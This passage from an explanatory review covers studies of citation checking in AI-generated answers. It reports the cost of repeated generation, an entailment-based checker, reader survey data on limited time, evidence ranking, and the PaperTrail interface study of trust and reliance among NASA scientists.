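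Some quality checks cost more than they appear to because they require repeated attempts. Worledge and colleagues generated each quoted answer in their experiment ten times and kept the version with the fewest unquoted words. They acknowledge that their systems were too slow and inefficient for ordinary use.

A cheaper checker isn't always worse. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that checks each statement against the retrieved passages. On 200 questions, the system gave more accurate answers and better citations when a separate entailment model did the checking than when the general model that wrote the answers also checked them. The two checkers were similar in size and running cost, and both were far cheaper than DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model the researchers also tried.

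### Do readers use the evidence?

Exact quotations are most useful if somebody reads them. A 2024 user study described by Schreieder and colleagues found that citations alone can make an answer seem more trustworthy, and a reader who trusts an answer because it has citations may not look further. Even people whose job includes checking may not have time. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 178 of 203 participants in a survey on peer review named lack of time as a difficulty, and 96 said that checking citations took substantial mental effort.

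Ranking the evidence can reduce this work. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared evidence that a model had ranked with evidence it had only selected. Participants verified claims successfully 94% of the time with ranked evidence, compared with 74% with selected evidence. They also read fewer sentences before deciding, an average of 2.48 instead of 3.85. Developers could therefore offset some of the extra reading that longer quotations require by putting the most useful sentences first.

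*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more detailed display changes what readers do. The interface splits a model's answer into claims and shows matching claims and evidence from the papers beside the answer. It also marks claims in the answer that seem unsupported and relevant claims from the papers that the answer omits.

Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used this interface for one editing task and a simpler interface for another. Each task started from an AI-written draft of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending a paper against criticism. The simpler interface also let them click on a sentence to see the exact source text, so the study compares two ways of showing evidence and has no condition without it.

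| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Reliance is 1 minus the share of the draft's words that a participant changes, ignoring common words such as "the". If a draft has 200 words, not counting the common ones, and a participant replaces 54 of them, the score is 1 − 54/200, or 0.73. PaperTrail made participants trust the model less, but they didn't edit its text significantly more. People who trusted the model more tended to keep more of its draft when they used the simpler interface (a correlation of 0.57), but this link almost disappeared with PaperTrail (0.06).

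Less editing can be a good result, because someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct should leave it alone. The measure counts changed words, whether or not the changes were improvements. PaperTrail's method of extracting claims recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims in tests on two existing datasets, so some of its warnings may have been wrong, and lower trust may not reflect better judgement. Planting known errors in the drafts would have shown whether the interface helped people find them.

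Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some because slow responses had kept them from using the information. Over half of the remaining participants mentioned lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The researchers had suggested 20 minutes per task, and participants sent PaperTrail about four messages on average. PaperTrail answered prepared questions instantly, but four new questions would have taken about six minutes, leaving less time to check the draft.
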